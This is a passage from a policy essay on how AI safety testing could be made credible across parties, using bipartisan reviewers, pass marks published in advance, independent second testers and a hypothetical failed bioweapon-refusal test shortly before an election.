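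Redactions are the harder part, since readers can't judge what they can't see. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacted its own report would have to give a reason, keep the missing passages for at least five years and send the full version to the Commerce Department. Officials there could then catch a company that hid a bad result by calling it a trade secret, but those officials would work for the president. Sending a copy to a reviewer from the other party would make the check more believable.

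Congress has long experience with reviewers of this sort, because senior members of both parties see classified intelligence, and the results have varied. After the 2016 election, the Senate intelligence committee examined secret evidence on Russian interference and published five volumes with broad support from both parties. The House intelligence committee had access to much the same kind of material, but in 2018 its Republicans and Democrats released rival memos about whether the FBI had misused its surveillance powers. Security clearances give both parties access to the evidence but don't ensure that either describes it honestly, and the public could not check either memo against the underlying documents.

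When the reviewers do agree, their agreement should make a finding more credible. A Republican who has read the secret file and confirms a finding that hurts Republicans would be in much the same position as the Republicans who affirmed Biden's victory. Nobody has tested whether such confirmation persuades people when the public can't see the evidence.

For the government's classified assessment of hacking abilities, the Federation of American Scientists suggests adding outside assessors from existing research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts keep them from depending on AI companies for money. The agencies would keep the final decision. The outside assessors could catch technical mistakes in work that only the National Security Agency would otherwise check. But the Defense Department would choose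 them, so they would do less to reassure a Democrat who distrusted a Republican administration, or a Republican who distrusted a Democratic one.

### A failed test in October

Suppose it is October 2028, a Republican is president, and the Republican candidate has promised not to slow AI down. A tester gives a popular model 500 requests for help with biological weapons. The model has to refuse 99 percent of them, or 495, to pass, but it refuses 485.

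The company would first say that the test requests were unrealistic, or that it had already fixed the problem in a newer version. Republicans would ask why the result had come out a month before the vote and which testers had once worked for groups that worry about human extinction. Democrats would defend the tester and probably exaggerate the result, treating a model that answers 15 of 500 harmful requests as if it were a working weapon. If the model had passed instead, Democrats would ask who had pressured the tester.

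Publishing the pass mark in the spring would rule out the claim that someone had changed it after seeing the results. It would also make it easy to check whether a model had failed through bad luck. A model that truly refused 99 percent of such requests would fail to refuse 15 or more in fewer than one in a thousand tests of 500 requests. The company could still argue that 99 percent was the wrong standard, but it would have to explain why it hadn't objected when the pass mark was published.

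Witnesses from both parties could answer the accusation of tampering, because the Republican witness would have signed to confirm which version of the model was tested and how the questions were drawn. A second tester might do more. If a British team had used its own questions and got 96 percent, Republicans who rejected the result would have to believe that the two teams had made separate errors or conspired. If the British team had passed the model, the dispute would continue past Election Day.

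A licensed verifier would have one advantage if it failed the company that hired it, because bias toward a client can explain a pass but not a failure. The verifier's weakness would be its license, which the administration could put under review that same week.

A board balanced between the parties would be either the best option or the worst, depending on whether its members voted across party lines. A Republican member's vote to confirm that a model had failed would do more for public trust than any technical appendix. If the board split by party, the public would see the result as partisan, and a commission built like the FEC might deadlock and issue no finding before the election.

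Republicans would find it hard to dismiss the federal testing center, since a Republican administration would be running it, but the center might not publish the result in October at all. Fixing the release date a year in advance would help, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics offers a precedent. On October 5, 2012, a month before Obama's reelection, the bureau reported that unemployment had fallen from 8.1 to 7.8 percent. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, suggested that Obama's team had changed the numbers. The bureau had set the date long before and used its usual methods, and Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, attacked the weak recovery instead of the statistics. The accusation never became the party's position. In 2025, however, the president himself called the bureau's numbers rigged and fired its commissioner, despite its fixed release schedule and established methods.

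Procedures can make a false accusation harder to sustain, but they can't stop a party's leader from making one. The cheapest useful combination is probably to publish the pass mark and release date in advance, have a witness from each party, and have a second tester use its own questions. This doesn't require a new agency, though the testers would need the company's cooperation.

In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured how a similar arrangement affected public trust in elections or vaccine advice. Nobody has measured how any of the six arrangements affects trust in AI evaluations.

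| Design | Evidence on trust across parties | Main weakness | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired officials and observers | A message about two-party oversight raised trust in elections | Can't show that the test measures danger; either side can obstruct | Partly tested |
| Balanced board with fixed terms | Politicians seldom attack the NTSB's findings | Deadlock, party-line votes, dismissals | Inferred |
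| Testing center set up by law | Support in Congress lasted through a change of president | Still answers to the administration | Inferred |
| Licensed private verifiers | Republicans liked outside auditors of elections; Democrats didn't | Can become a party symbol; officials control the license | Partly tested |
| Several separate testers | Rival vaccine advisers kept an audience in both parties | Honest testers often disagree | Partly tested |
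| Methods and pass mark published first | One small study of audit sample sizes | Companies can train for the test | Mostly inferred |
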